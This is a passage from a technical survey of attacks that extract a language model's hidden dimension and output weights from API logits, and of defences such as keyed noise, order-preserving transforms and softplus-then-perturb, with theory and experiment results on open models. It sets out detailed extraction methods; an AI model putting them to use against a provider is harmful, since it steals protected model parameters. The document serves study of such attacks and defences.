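With enough data, both bounds reach the monotone rank, but the data needed grows exponentially with that rank. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 1.02 billion ordered pairs, which is less than 2³⁰, so the VC rank cannot exceed 29. For the Radon rank, each prompt splits k tokens in at most 2k ways, counting a split and its reverse separately. A million prompts could therefore produce all the splits of at most 25 tokens, which gives a bound of 24. Neither bound is useful for a model with h = 4,096.

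The bounds can also be too low for small tables. Lienkaemper gives a five-by-five table with a Radon rank of 2 but a monotone rank of 3. Its order doesn't fit any five points in a plane, because its splits require point 1 to lie inside the triangle formed by points 2, 3 and 5, and the straight line from point 1 to point 4 to leave that triangle through two different sides.

The sign rank gives a stronger bound. Jürgen Forster proved that a table of m rows and n columns, filled with +1 and −1, has a sign rank of at least √(mn) divided by its largest singular value. Lienkaemper uses this theorem to construct N-by-N tables with a monotone rank of at least √N − 1, or about 180 for N = 32,768. An attacker who applies Forster's theorem to splits of 32,000 tokens can get a lower bound on the sign rank of at most √32,000, or about 179, which is still far below 4,096.

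### Hardness in the worst case

Lienkaemper also proves that deciding whether a table has monotone rank 2 is NP-hard, so no efficient method can get every case right unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof uses the orders in which a line sweeping across a plane meets a set of points. As the direction of the sweep turns through a full circle, the order changes by swaps between neighbours. Some lists of orders obey all the rules for such swaps even though no set of points produces them. Deciding whether a set of points produces a given list is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Lienkaemper makes each order in such a list a column of a table, which has monotone rank 2 exactly when the points exist.

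This gives a provider little reassurance. The hard tables come from lists that may or may not correspond to real points, whereas a logit matrix always comes from real points, the rows of W. The attacker already knows that a low-rank explanation exists and only wants to know its rank. An approximate rank may be enough, because model widths are usually round numbers such as 2,048 or 4,096. The provider also cannot make the order harder to analyse by applying an order-preserving transform, because the transform does not change the order.

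An easier version of the problem keeps the combinatorial rules that real points obey but does not require the points to exist. For rank 2, this version takes only about m²n steps for a table of m rows and n columns. A table that fails this test must have a monotone rank above 2. Lienkaemper leaves open whether an efficient test exists for higher ranks.

None of this shows that typical logit matrices are easy to analyse. Boyle and colleagues found signs of h in the order by experiment, which the hardness theorem neither predicts nor rules out.

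### Counting the possible orders

Another approach is to count the orders that a model of a given width can produce. For each pair of tokens, the hidden states that give both the same logit form a hyperplane through the origin, and the order of the two tokens reverses across it. The order of the whole vocabulary changes only when the hidden state crosses one of these hyperplanes, so the number of possible orders equals the number of regions the hyperplanes divide the space into.

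With V = 32,000 there are m = V(V − 1)/2 = 511,984,000 hyperplanes. A standard formula says that m hyperplanes through the origin of an h-dimensional space create at most

2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, h − 1)]

regions. The last term is far larger than the rest put together. For h = 4,096, its size in powers of two is

log₂ C(m − 1, 4,095) ≈ 4,095 × log₂ m − log₂(4,095!) ≈ 118,475 − 43,238 = 75,237

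The factor of 2 at the front adds one more, so the bound is about 2^75,240.

The true number is smaller because the hyperplanes aren't independent. Where A ties with B and B ties with C, A must also tie with C, so those three hyperplanes meet in the same place. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, found the exact number, Q(n, d), for n points in d dimensions. Cover's illustration is an art judge who scores n paintings by a weighted average of d attributes and can produce only some of the possible rankings, whatever the weights. The formula adds one point at a time:

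Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n × Q(n, d − 1)

The recurrence starts from Q(2, d) = 2 and Q(n, 1) = 2. Four points in a plane give 12 of the 24 possible orders if no three lie on a line. The toy model gives only eight because A, C and D lie on a line.

| Orders of 32,000 tokens | Number |
|---|---|
| All permutations | about 2^432,750 |
| Upper bound from hyperplanes, h = 4,096 | about 2^75,240 |
| Cover's exact count, h = 4,096 | about 2^74,700 |

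Cover also expresses the fraction of possible orders in terms of flips of n − 2 coins, whose chances of heads are 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/n. The chance that a random permutation is possible in h dimensions equals the chance of getting at most h − 1 tails. For 32,000 tokens and h = 4,096, that requires at least 27,903 heads from 31,998 flips, but the expected number is between nine and ten. A random permutation is therefore likely to be possible only when h is within about ten of the vocabulary size.

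An attacker who doesn't know W can't detect this structure from one prompt, because it is easy to choose 32,000 points that produce any single order. With more prompts, the same points must produce every order, which eventually becomes restrictive. If each weight in W has 16 bits, W has 16 × 4,096 × 32,000 bits, or about 2.1 billion. Each prompt's order has about 358,050 fewer bits of freedom than an arbitrary permutation. Beyond about 5,900 prompts, these missing bits add up to more than the bits in W, so a table of random orders would almost never fit any such model.

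The order of the whole vocabulary on several thousand prompts therefore contains enough information, in principle, to distinguish a model with h = 4,096 from random orders. The count doesn't give the attacker a way to check whether a suitable W exists. Random orders are also the wrong comparison, because common words outrank rare ones on most prompts in language models of any width. An attacker trying to find h has to distinguish 4,096 from, say, 5,120, and models of those two widths may produce similar orders.

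The attacker also needs to rank enough tokens. Cover shows that n tokens in general position can appear in all n! orders once d reaches n − 1. A model with h = 4,096 can therefore produce every order of 4,097 such tokens. An attacker who sees only the order of the same 4,097 tokens on every prompt can't rule out that width, however many prompts they send.

### From orders back to positions

Recovering W from the order is harder than finding h, because the attacker has to work out where the tokens lie. In the toy model, moving A to any other position between C and D leaves the same eight orders possible, so even an attacker who saw the order for every hidden state couldn't tell that A was exactly halfway between them.

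Statisticians and psychologists study a similar problem called ordinal embedding, where they place items as points using only comparisons such as "A is closer to B than to C". Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved a conjecture from the 1960s that the full set of such comparisons approximately determines the positions of a large finite set of points, except for overall scale and any shift, rotation or reflection. *Local Ordinal Embedding* (2014) showed that comparisons within local neighbourhoods are enough as the number of points grows, and gave a practical algorithm for the general problem.

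The closest match to a language model is a variant called internal unfolding, in which each person ranks a set of objects by how close they are to that person's own position. The task is to locate both the people and the objects from these rankings. Prompts correspond to people and tokens to objects. In *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*, Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023) prove that under mild conditions the rankings determine the positions in the limit of very many points. They note that the proof doesn't show how to compute them.

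This theory doesn't carry over directly to W, because it concerns distances, whereas a logit is a product of a hidden state and a token's row. The unknown matrix G can change the distances between tokens without changing any logit. Adding the same vector to every token's row also leaves the order unchanged, because it shifts all of a prompt's logits equally. At best, the order can reveal W up to G and an unknown shift.

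The other reason is that the theory applies when the points fill a region of space. In 4,096 dimensions, a grid with just two positions along each axis has 2^4,096 points, so 32,000 tokens are far too few to fill a region. With finitely many points, the order always leaves some freedom in their positions. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that a person's ranking of objects only narrows that person's position down to a region, even when the objects' positions are known.

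Computation is another obstacle. *Revealing the Basis* (Anderton, 2018) reports that optimisation methods scale badly and often get stuck on poor solutions. It proposes an alternative that also estimates the number of dimensions, which an attacker looking for h would want to know. This method gives worse positions than the best solution optimisation could find, but is more reliable than the solutions optimisation often does find. Errors in the comparisons add to the difficulty. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) gives guarantees for some kinds of error, while *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) lists as an open question how many wrong comparisons exact methods can tolerate.

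The order of outputs within each prompt completely hides the length of the hidden state, as a random scale for each prompt would. An attacker who has only this order therefore can't recover the ellipsoid that normalisation creates.

An API that adds logit bias before the transform loses much of this protection, because the attacker can then measure the gaps between logits instead of inferring positions from order alone.

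### When the secret function stays the same

An attacker usually has more information than the order. If the provider applies one fixed function to every logit, the attacker can search for an inverse that restores the low rank. In Lienkaemper's example, taking logarithms does this. The attacker doesn't need to know the 10 in exp(x/10), because omitting it only rescales the table.

An attacker who can't guess the type of function could approximate its inverse with many short straight segments. Ganea and colleagues prove that increasing piecewise-linear functions can approximate any smooth increasing function with bounded slope on a bounded interval, and they used 100,000 segments in one of their models. A table with V rows and N columns must satisfy (V − h)(N − h) independent conditions to have rank h. For V = 32,000, h = 4,096 and N = 5,000 prompts, there are about 25.2 million conditions,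 compared with 100,000 unknown slopes.

Changing the function from prompt to prompt adds only limited protection if each version is simple. A function with 1,000 adjustable numbers per prompt adds 5 million unknowns over 5,000 prompts, still well below 25.2 million. The protection is much stronger if the function can set each prompt's 32,000 scores almost freely, as long as it preserves their order. This creates 160 million unknowns and leaves the attacker with little more than the order.

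An attacker may fail to find the right function even with more conditions than unknowns. Nearly flat functions make any table appear to have low rank, so the attacker has to exclude them, and the search may settle on the wrong function. Rounding and noise make both problems worse, because the correct inverse then no longer gives a table of exactly rank h.

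## Theory and simulation: recovering low rank under noise

Noise can hide the rank of a logit matrix even from an attacker who knows the transform. Suppose an attacker has complete logit vectors for N prompts, and the provider has added to every entry an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The attacker sees A + E, where A is the true logit matrix, which has rank h, and E is the matrix of errors.

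### When noise swamps a direction

The errors follow no low-rank pattern, so A + E almost certainly has full rank. The attacker has to look for a drop in the singular values instead of waiting for them to reach zero. Weyl's inequality, from 1912, limits how far the errors can move each singular value:

|s_i(A + E) − s_i(A)| ≤ s_1(E)

Here s_i(A) is the i-th largest singular value of A. The right-hand side is the largest singular value of the error table, which is close to σ(√N + √V) when the table is large. With N = 10,000 prompts and V = 32,000 tokens, this is about 279σ.

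All the singular values of A after the h-th are zero, so the corresponding values of A + E can't exceed about 279σ. The h-th value can't fall by more than that amount, so it is sure to stay above the later values if it is more than 558σ in A.

This guarantee covers errors arranged in the worst possible way, and random errors do less damage. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, found a sharp threshold for them. Rescaled to this case, the threshold is σ(NV)^(1/4), or about 134σ. A direction with a true singular value below it disappears into the noise. A direction with a true singular value s above it stands out, and its observed singular value is

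√((s² + σ²N)(s² + σ²V)) / s

Their formulas also give the angle between a true direction and the one the attacker recovers. The last column below is the squared cosine of that angle, measured across the tokens, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| True singular value | Observed singular value | Match with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100σ | 279σ (the edge of the noise) | 0 |
| 150σ | 281σ | 0.15 |
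| 200σ | 300σ | 0.44 |
| 400σ | 452σ | 0.82 |
| 1,000σ | 1,021σ | 0.97 |

To recover h, an attacker needs the signal in each direction to exceed the edge of the noise. Recovering W also requires the match to be close to 1, which takes a much stronger signal.

The theorem assumes that the number of signal directions stays fixed as the table grows. A logit matrix with h = 4,096 and 10,000 prompts doesn't fit this assumption well, so the thresholds are only a rough guide. For example, if all 4,096 directions were far stronger than the noise, the noise outside them would behave like a 5,904 by 27,904 table, and its edge would be at about 244σ instead of 279σ.

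Suppose a model's logits have a standard deviation of t and the model uses all 4,096 directions equally. Each singular value is then t√(NV/h), or about 280t, so even noise as large as the logits (σ = t) would leave every direction above the threshold of 134σ. Real models use some directions much less than others. GPT-2 Small, for example, has eleven barely detectable dimensions. Moderate noise would hide the weakest directions first and make the attacker's count too low, though the attacker might still guess h by rounding the count up to a common model width.

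Rounding acts like weak noise. Rounding to one decimal place causes errors with a standard deviation of about 0.03, which puts the edge of the noise at about 8. If t is 1 in the example above, the singular values are about 280, so rounding would hardly hinder the attacker.

### Averaging

If the provider draws fresh noise for every query, averaging the answers to k repeats of each prompt reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ/√k. With 100 repeats, the edge of the noise falls from 279σ to 27.9σ and the threshold from 134σ to 13.4σ.

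Averaging fails against the keyed noise of Boyle and colleagues because a repeated prompt returns the same noisy values. Rounding errors also repeat, but if the API adds logit bias before it rounds, the attacker can add a slightly different bias each time, subtract it from the answer, and average the results.

Averaging logits across unrelated prompts does little to help an attacker overcome keyed noise. As Boyle and colleagues point out, the averaged true logits would still lie in the same h-dimensional subspace, but averaging shrinks the differences between the prompts' logits about as fast as it shrinks the noise.

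Adding the new prompts to the table as extra columns works better. With 16 times as many prompts, each true singular value becomes about four times as large, while the threshold only doubles. Directions that are undetectable with 10,000 prompts could therefore become detectable with 160,000. If the noise were fresh on each query, the attacker could use the same number of queries to send each original prompt 16 times, which would cut the threshold to a quarter. Keyed noise thus reduces the attacker's gain from fourfold to twofold, but doesn't remove it. These figures come from the threshold formula, not an experiment, and assume that the errors are unrelated to the logits and equally large for every token.

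The attacker could also use nearly identical prompts. A small change to a prompt may barely change the hidden state, but the secret key makes the noise completely different even then. Averaging over many such prompts would remove much of the noise and keep most of the signal. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that added noise may be vulnerable to sophisticated averaging attacks, which is one reason they also consider applying softplus before the noise.

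### Counting dimensions and recovering weights

Khilar also simulated the attack with independent noise on a toy model with h = 64 and logits of typical size 1. Khilar is an independent researcher and calls the short preprint's contributions modest.

| Noise σ | Estimated h | 64th singular value divided by the 65th | Typical error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 64 | 2,490 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248 | 0.0003 |
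| 0.1 | 64 | 24.6 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.56 | 0.036 |

The attack found the correct dimension at every noise level, including σ = 1, where the noise was as large as the logits and the scores would be of little use to customers. The error in W grew in proportion to the noise, at about 0.036σ. Khilar concludes that the attack can recover the dimension despite noise, but that noise easily degrades its estimate of the weights.

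The ratio in the third column also fell in proportion to the noise. If that continued, the drop would vanish at a σ of about 2.5, so the dimension is robust only to limited noise. The simulation can't show how a large model would behave, since a large model's weakest directions may be far fainter than its strongest. When Khilar confined the toy model's hidden states to fewer directions, the attack returned that smaller number instead of the nominal width.

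### Large errors in a few entries

A provider could instead leave most scores alone and change a few of them by a lot. A handful of huge errors can ruin an ordinary singular value count, but a method called robust PCA can sometimes remove them. (PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the strongest directions in a table, much as the singular-value attack does.) Robust PCA splits the observed table M into two parts, L and S, by solving

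minimise ‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖_1, subject to L + S = M

‖L‖_* is the sum of the singular values of L, and keeping it small favours a low-rank table. ‖S‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, and keeping it small favours a table that is mostly zeros. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Boyle and colleagues restate a theorem by Emmanuel Candès and co-authors that gives conditions under which this recovers the true table exactly, however large the errors are:

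- The errors fall on randomly chosen entries and affect no more than a fixed fraction of the table. In numerical tests, the method worked with errors in up to 10 per cent of entries.
- The low-rank part is spread out, so that no few tokens or prompts carry most of a direction. A number μ, which is at least 1, measures how far the table falls short of this.
- The rank is at most ρ × min(N, V) / (μ × (log max(N, V))²), where ρ is a constant.

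A logit matrix fails the last condition by a wide margin. With 10,000 prompts, 32,000 tokens and ρ = μ = 1, the condition limits the rank to 93. Raising the number of prompts to 32,000 increases the limit to only 297. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for h = 4,096, though the method might still work above the limit. In tests on Mistral-7B, Boyle and colleagues found that the method had no clear advantage over the ordinary attack.

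Robust PCA also doesn't help against a curved transform or noise on every score, because both change almost every entry. A variant tolerates small errors in every entry as well as large errors in a few.

### Fitting an unknown function and a low-rank table together

The methods so far assume that the attacker sees logits plus noise. If the provider has also applied a secret increasing function, the attacker has to estimate the function and the low-rank table at the same time. Ganti, Balzano and Willett (2015), in *Matrix Completion Under Monotonic Single Index Models*, designed a method for a similar problem in recommender systems, where the aim is to predict missing ratings. Film ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, for example, may be a distorted version of underlying preferences that form a low-rank table.

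They assume that X = g(Z) + noise, where Z is the low-rank table and g is one unknown increasing function with a known limit L on its slope. The method alternates between estimating Z and g:

1. It takes the observed table, suitably scaled, as the first guess for Z, and a straight line as the first guess for g.
2. It computes g(Z) and compares it with the observed scores. Where g(Z) is too high, it lowers that entry of Z by a small multiple of the error, and where g(Z) is too low, it raises the entry.
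3. It computes the singular values of the new Z, keeps the r largest, and sets the rest to zero, which brings the rank back to r.
4. It sorts the entries of Z and fits a new g, choosing the increasing function with slope at most L that comes closest to the observed scores.
5. It returns to step 2 and continues until the fit stops improving.

In the toy model, if the provider had cubed the logits, step 3 would keep Z at rank 2, and step 4 would gradually bend the straight line towards a cubic curve.

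The method needs a value for r, which an attacker trying to find h doesn't know. Ganti and colleagues start with a small r and increase it whenever progress stalls. An attacker could do the same and estimate h as the smallest r that fits the scores to within the noise.

Ordinary least squares would also multiply each error by the slope of g, but Step 2 deliberately leaves the slope out. This corresponds to a different measure of fit, which has no false minima in Z when g is known. It also avoids estimating the slope of a function that is itself uncertain.

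Ganti and colleagues prove an error bound for a single round of the method. For a table with m columns, at least as many rows, and entries between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most about √(r/m) plus a term that shrinks as the number of observed entries grows. The bound depends on r, the rank of Z, and not on the much higher rank of g(Z), which is encouraging for an attacker.

For a logit matrix, however, the bound is weak. With r = 4,096 and m = 10,000, √(r/m) is 0.64, while guessing zero for every entry would give an error of at most 1. The bound also covers the error in g(Z), the transformed scores the attacker already has, rather than the error in Z, the matrix the attacker wants to recover. It also assumes that no single direction dominates Z, but common words outrank rare ones on most prompts, which probably creates one very strong direction.

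In their experiments, Ganti and colleagues hid part of each table and compared how well the method and standard low-rank completion predicted it. This also differs from what an attacker needs.

| Data | Size of table | Error, standard method | Error, one round | Error, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper recommendations | 3,426 × 50 | 0.403 | 0.425 | 0.297 |
| Joke ratings (Jester-3) | 24,938 × 100 | 6.87 | 5.33 | 5.23 |
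| Film ratings (ML-100k) | 1,682 × 943 | 3.31 | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| Photograph (Cameraman) | 1,536 × 512 | 0.075 | 0.166 | 0.069 |

The full method did best on all four, but a single round of it, the case the theorem covers, did worse than the standard method on two. In simulations with 30-by-20 tables of rank 5, every method did worse as the function became steeper. None of these tests checked whether the method recovered the true rank or the true function.

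A logit matrix meets the main assumption if the provider applies one fixed function to the raw logits of every prompt. An attacker with full logit vectors also has no missing entries, which is an advantage over film ratings. If the provider changes the function from prompt to prompt, the method doesn't apply as it stands. The same problem arises if the provider transforms the logits before softmax, because each prompt's logprobs then contain a separate unknown constant. Ganti and colleagues cite earlier work that fits a separate function to each row of a table, but that work was about ranking and gave no guarantees.

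### Replacing scores with ranks

An attacker who expects a different function for each prompt can ignore the values and use only their order. Statisticians have developed versions of PCA that do this, called semiparametric PCA and copula PCA. These methods assume that each variable had a normal (bell-shaped) distribution before an unknown increasing function distorted it. Here each prompt is a variable and each token is an observation, so every prompt may have its own function.

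The simplest version uses normal scores. For each prompt, the attacker sorts the V tokens by output, from lowest to highest, and replaces the r-th output with the r/(V + 1) quantile of the standard normal distribution. With 32,000 tokens, the lowest gets about −4, the middle one about 0 and the highest about 4.

If a prompt's true logits are normally distributed, the normal scores are close to the logits, apart from a shift and a change of scale, whatever increasing function the provider used. The shift and change of scale raise the rank by at most one, so the usual singular value count should work again.

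Real logits won't be exactly normal, so the normal scores will be a nonlinear function of them, which will add some variation in extra directions. If the distribution has the same shape on every prompt, this function is also the same on every prompt, and the attacker may be able to correct for it because the problem reduces to the easier one of a single shared function. The attacker could also replace the normal distribution with the distribution shape of the logits in a similar open model.

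Boyle and colleagues came close to testing this method on a real model when they tried to make noise that preserves order. For each prompt, they drew one random normal number per token and arranged the numbers in the same order as Mistral-7B's logits. A sorted sample of 32,000 normal numbers is almost the same as a list of normal scores. The singular values of the resulting table indicated the model's hidden dimension.

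Another version uses Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. For two prompts, the attacker goes through every pair of tokens, subtracts the number of pairs that the prompts rank in opposite ways from the number they rank the same way, and divides by the total. In the toy model, prompts 1 and 2 agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so τ = 1/3. If the two sets of logits have a joint normal distribution, their correlation is

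ρ = sin(πτ/2)

For the toy model, this gives 0.5. The actual correlation is 0.38, but four tokens are too few for a good estimate. With 32,000 tokens, the typical error for two unrelated prompts would be about 0.006.

The attacker estimates the correlation for every pair of prompts, arranges the estimates in an N-by-N matrix, and counts its large singular values. The matrix of true correlations has rank at most h. Small errors in the estimates act as noise, so the attacker may miss the directions with the smallest singular values.

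Neither version needs the function to be the same across prompts, so they are the most direct threat to a provider who changes it each time. Within a prompt, they need the function to be the same for every token, and the order of many tokens, not just the top few. The assumption about normal distributions is harder to judge because it treats the rows of W as random draws from one distribution, whereas real tokens probably form clusters, such as words in one language or symbols used in code.

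Noise affects these methods only when it changes the order of the tokens. Small amounts of noise mostly swap tokens with nearly equal logits, which hardly changes their normal scores. If the provider adds noise before applying the transform, the transform's steepness has no effect because the transform preserves the noisy order. If the provider adds it afterwards, even weak noise can scramble the order of tokens on a flat part of the function, where scores are almost equal.

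### Limits for noisy, nonlinear outputs

Whether the noise comes before or after the function also matters for ordinary singular value counts. *Spectral Properties of Elementwise-Transformed Spiked Matrices* (Feldman, 2023) studies the case where the noise comes first, so the attacker sees f(signal + noise), with the same function f applied to every entry. In very large tables, the result behaves like the original signal plus noise, with the signal multiplied by a number τ (unrelated to Kendall's tau). For a smooth function, τ is the average slope of f over the noise, divided by the standard deviation of f(noise). The threshold for detecting a direction is 1/τ times as high as it would be without f.

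These values are for normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The result for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, comes from Feldman, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Function | τ | Increase in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.96 | 4% |
| ReLU | 0.86 | 17% |
| Sign only (positive or negative) | 0.80 | 25% |
| Cube | 0.77 | 29% |
| Fifth power | 0.49 | 105% |

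With normal noise, τ is positive for every increasing function, so an order-preserving transform can raise the threshold but can't make it infinite. A function that doesn't preserve order, such as the absolute value, can have τ = 0, and the signal then has to grow with the size of the table before an attacker can detect it.

The shape of the noise also affects recovery. Feldman shows that an attacker who knows the noise distribution can lower the threshold by applying a function of their own, unless the noise is normal. For one two-peaked distribution, the best function lowers the threshold by about 41 per cent. Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces enormous errors, makes ordinary PCA fail, but setting every value beyond about ±2.03 to zero makes recovery possible. Normal noise is therefore the safest choice for a provider in this setting.

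However, the theorem assumes a fixed number of directions and requires every entry of the signal to be very small compared with the noise. An API that returned such scores would be almost useless, because each score would be mostly noise. In a useful API, the logits are larger than the noise, and the function distorts the logits themselves, which creates the many extra directions that make a rank count fail.

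Mergny, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental limits of Non-Linear Low-Rank Matrix Estimation*, ask what any method could achieve, including when noise comes after the function. They consider a signal of rank one and assume that the attacker knows both the function and the distribution of the noise. For an N-by-N table, the signal has to grow in proportion to

N^(½(1 − 1/k))

where k depends on how the function and the noise respond to very weak signals. If the output responds in proportion to the signal, k is 1 and the signal doesn't need to grow. If it responds only to the square of the signal, k is 2 and the signal has to grow as N^(1/4), and if only to the cube, k is 3 and it has to grow as N^(1/3). For N = 10,000, these factors are 10 and about 22.

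One of their examples with k = 3 is w − tanh(w) + (2/15)w⁵, with noise added afterwards. Its slope is tanh²(w) + (2/3)w⁴, which is positive everywhere except at zero, so the function is strictly increasing. But it is nearly flat around zero and turns a signal of 0.1 into about 0.0003, which the noise obscures. An order-preserving function can therefore make a weak signal much harder to recover when noise is added after it.

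A provider would find this hard to use, because the function only suppresses logits close to the flat point. Logits spread over a wide range would mostly fall on steeper parts, and a function flat over the whole range would give customers scores they could barely tell apart.

Related work also concentrates on rank one. In *Spectral Phase Transitions in Non-Linear Wigner Spiked Models*, Guionnet, Ko and colleagues (2023) found the same growth rate for the threshold at which a signal becomes visible among the largest eigenvalues. In *Signal-Plus-Noise Decomposition of Nonlinear Spiked Random Matrix Models*, Moniri and Hassani (2024) also let the signal grow with the size of the table.

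Rank one is a special case because raising every entry to the same power doesn't increase the rank. If each entry is a product x_i x_j, cubing it gives x_i³x_j³, so the matrix still has rank one. But cubing the logits of a model with h = 4,096 can greatly increase the rank. These results therefore don't show how much noise would protect a real logit matrix after a curved transform, even one that is public and the same for every prompt.

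## Experiments on open models: transforms tested against dimension extraction

Open models have a published hidden dimension, so researchers can check an attack's result against it. Carlini and colleagues ran the singular-value attack on six of these models with no defence in place.

| Model | True h | Recovered h | Typical error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
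| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

The last column gives the error that remains after choosing the best matrix G. A randomly initialised layer has an error of about 0.02, 33 to 670 times the errors in that column.

Carlini and colleagues traced GPT-2 Small's shortfall to its hidden states, which varied in only 757 directions across 10,000 queries at ordinary precision. At 64-bit precision, they varied in all 768 directions, but far less in about a dozen of them than in the rest.

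Storing the model's weights at lower precision doesn't stop the attack. Carlini and colleagues tried LLaMA 7B with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights and recovered the same hidden dimension h from the same number of queries. Rounded weights still multiply a hidden state of length h, so the logits keep their low rank. Chen and Gong also got a clear dimension count from logits they had reconstructed through rounding errors. Their test layer had 64 dimensions, and the singular values dropped by a factor of at least 30,000 after the 64th.

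### Noise without a transform

Boyle and colleagues tested their defences mainly on Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. They sent it 10,000 prompts, each made of two random tokens. The BLAKE3 hash function generated the keyed noise from each prompt's hidden state.

Their simplest noise adds a constant to a random share of the tokens. When they added 0.1 to half the tokens, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096. Adding 0.5 reduced the drop to a bend in the curve, and when they added 1 or 2, they could see nothing unusual there. The size of the constant seemed to matter more than the share of tokens it affected.

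These results give a rough idea of how strong Mistral's weakest directions are. Adding 0.5 to half the tokens is equivalent to noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.25, and adding 1 is equivalent to noise with σ of 0.5. The threshold formula for noisy tables gives about 134σ here, so the weakest directions would have singular values between about 34 and 67. The idealised model in the noise calculations, which used every direction equally, had singular values of about 280 with logits of standard deviation 1. A real model is therefore probably much easier to protect with noise than the idealised one.

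The attack's success also depends on how the attacker reads the curve. Boyle and colleagues score it with an automatic rule that picks the largest gap between neighbouring singular values, which can miss a bend that a person would see on a graph. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes a rule that picks the sharpest bend within a range of plausible positions. This rule was designed for rounding errors, not deliberate noise, but an attacker who used it might tolerate somewhat more noise than Boyle and colleagues' scores suggest.

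Boyle and colleagues also tried to average the noise away, using a constant of 2 on half the tokens. When they drew fresh noise for every query, averaging about 40 answers per prompt exposed h. With keyed noise, h stayed hidden even after they averaged 50 tables, each built from 10,000 different prompts. They leave open whether more averaging would expose it.

However, an attacker would do better to put all 500,000 prompts into one large table than to average them. By the same threshold formula, this would help as much as cutting σ from 1 to about 0.38 in the original table. Boyle and colleagues could still see a bend at σ = 0.25 but not at 0.5, so the attack might have worked.

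Hashing the hidden state could also be a problem on a real server, because the same prompt can produce slightly different hidden states depending on which other requests the server processes at the same time. Even a tiny difference gives completely new noise, so an attacker could repeat a prompt and average out the noise. Boyle and colleagues mention hashing the whole prompt as an alternative, which would avoid this.

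Adding noise directly to the logits makes the model worse. Adding 2 to the logits of half the tokens is equivalent to a known text-watermarking scheme. Boyle and colleagues cite earlier findings that this scheme does little harm to text, but in their own tests it cut Mistral's score on the MMLU exam from 57.78 to 49.28 per cent.

Some kinds of noise degraded the output of GPT-2, the smaller model, more than Mistral's. Boyle and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3 8B, to measure the perplexity of the generated text, where a lower score means the text is more predictable and is considered better. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 on a quarter of the tokens raised Mistral's perplexity by 5 per cent, from 3.40 to 3.58, and GPT-2's by 64 per cent, from 19.34 to 31.63.

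### Transforms that keep the order

Because noise reorders the tokens, Boyle and colleagues looked for changes that keep their order. One multiplied the logits by 1 + ε, with ε drawn at random between 0 and 10. They call this row-wise noise, which appears to mean one factor for each prompt. The attack still found h, even though the change made the output much worse. This is expected if each prompt has a single factor, because scaling a prompt's logits doesn't change the rank of the logit matrix.

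They also tried adding sorted noise to the logits. For each prompt, they gave larger random numbers to higher-ranked tokens, so the order stayed the same. But the table of sorted noise alone was enough to reveal Mistral's hidden dimension.

This happens because sorting removes almost all of the noise's randomness. For example, the median of 32,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is nearly always within 0.02 of zero. A token's noise therefore depends almost entirely on its position in the ranking, and the secret key makes little difference.

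Adding sorted noise is also an order-preserving transform. It raises higher-scoring tokens by larger amounts, so within each prompt the new score is an increasing function of the old one.

The experiment used only the order of the logits. Boyle and colleagues present it as a failed defence, but it also suggests that an attacker who replaces each prompt's outputs with normal scores could find h on a real model. No strictly increasing transform would stop this, even if the provider kept it secret and changed it for every prompt. This is an inference from one result on one model.

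A possible explanation is that sorted logits have a similar shape on every prompt, so a token's rank predicts its logit well. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) reports that ordered logits follow an approximately log-linear curve across contexts, architectures and model sizes. It also finds that part of this regularity comes from sorting itself and would appear in sorted random numbers too. Sorted noise would then apply roughly the same curve to the logits on every prompt, which distorts the table but apparently not enough to hide the drop at h.

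*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) also finds that rankings reveal something about the model that produced them. It argues statistically, and checks by experiment, that the limited set of rankings a model can produce is unique to that model. The same holds for rankings of only the top k tokens when k is large enough. An order-preserving transform would not remove this signature, because it doesn't change the rankings.

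An attack on rankings still needs a lot of data. Boyle and colleagues had the order of all 32,000 tokens on 10,000 prompts, and they didn't test how few tokens would be enough. They used random two-token prompts, didn't try to recover W from the order, and didn't try other models. Commercial APIs show only a few top tokens directly, so an attacker would first have to recover the rest of the ranking.

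### Softplus followed by noise

Boyle and colleagues therefore proposed a defence that combines a curved transform with noise, which they call softplus-then-perturb. It replaces each logit z with

y = softplus(αz) + noise

where α is a random number between 1 and 4, drawn separately for each prompt. The model chooses its next token from the altered scores, so the defence changes the text as well as the reported numbers.

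Softplus without the noise failed. Inverting it gives αz, which is the original column multiplied by an unknown number, and the singular values again dropped sharply at 4,096.

They then added 1 to a random share of the softplus outputs. To attack this, they shifted each prompt's scores so that every prompt had the same average, replaced any score at or below zero with a tiny positive number, and then inverted softplus. With half the tokens affected, the estimate was about 3,600. Rounding that to a common model width might still give the wrong answer, because some open models have a width of 3,584.

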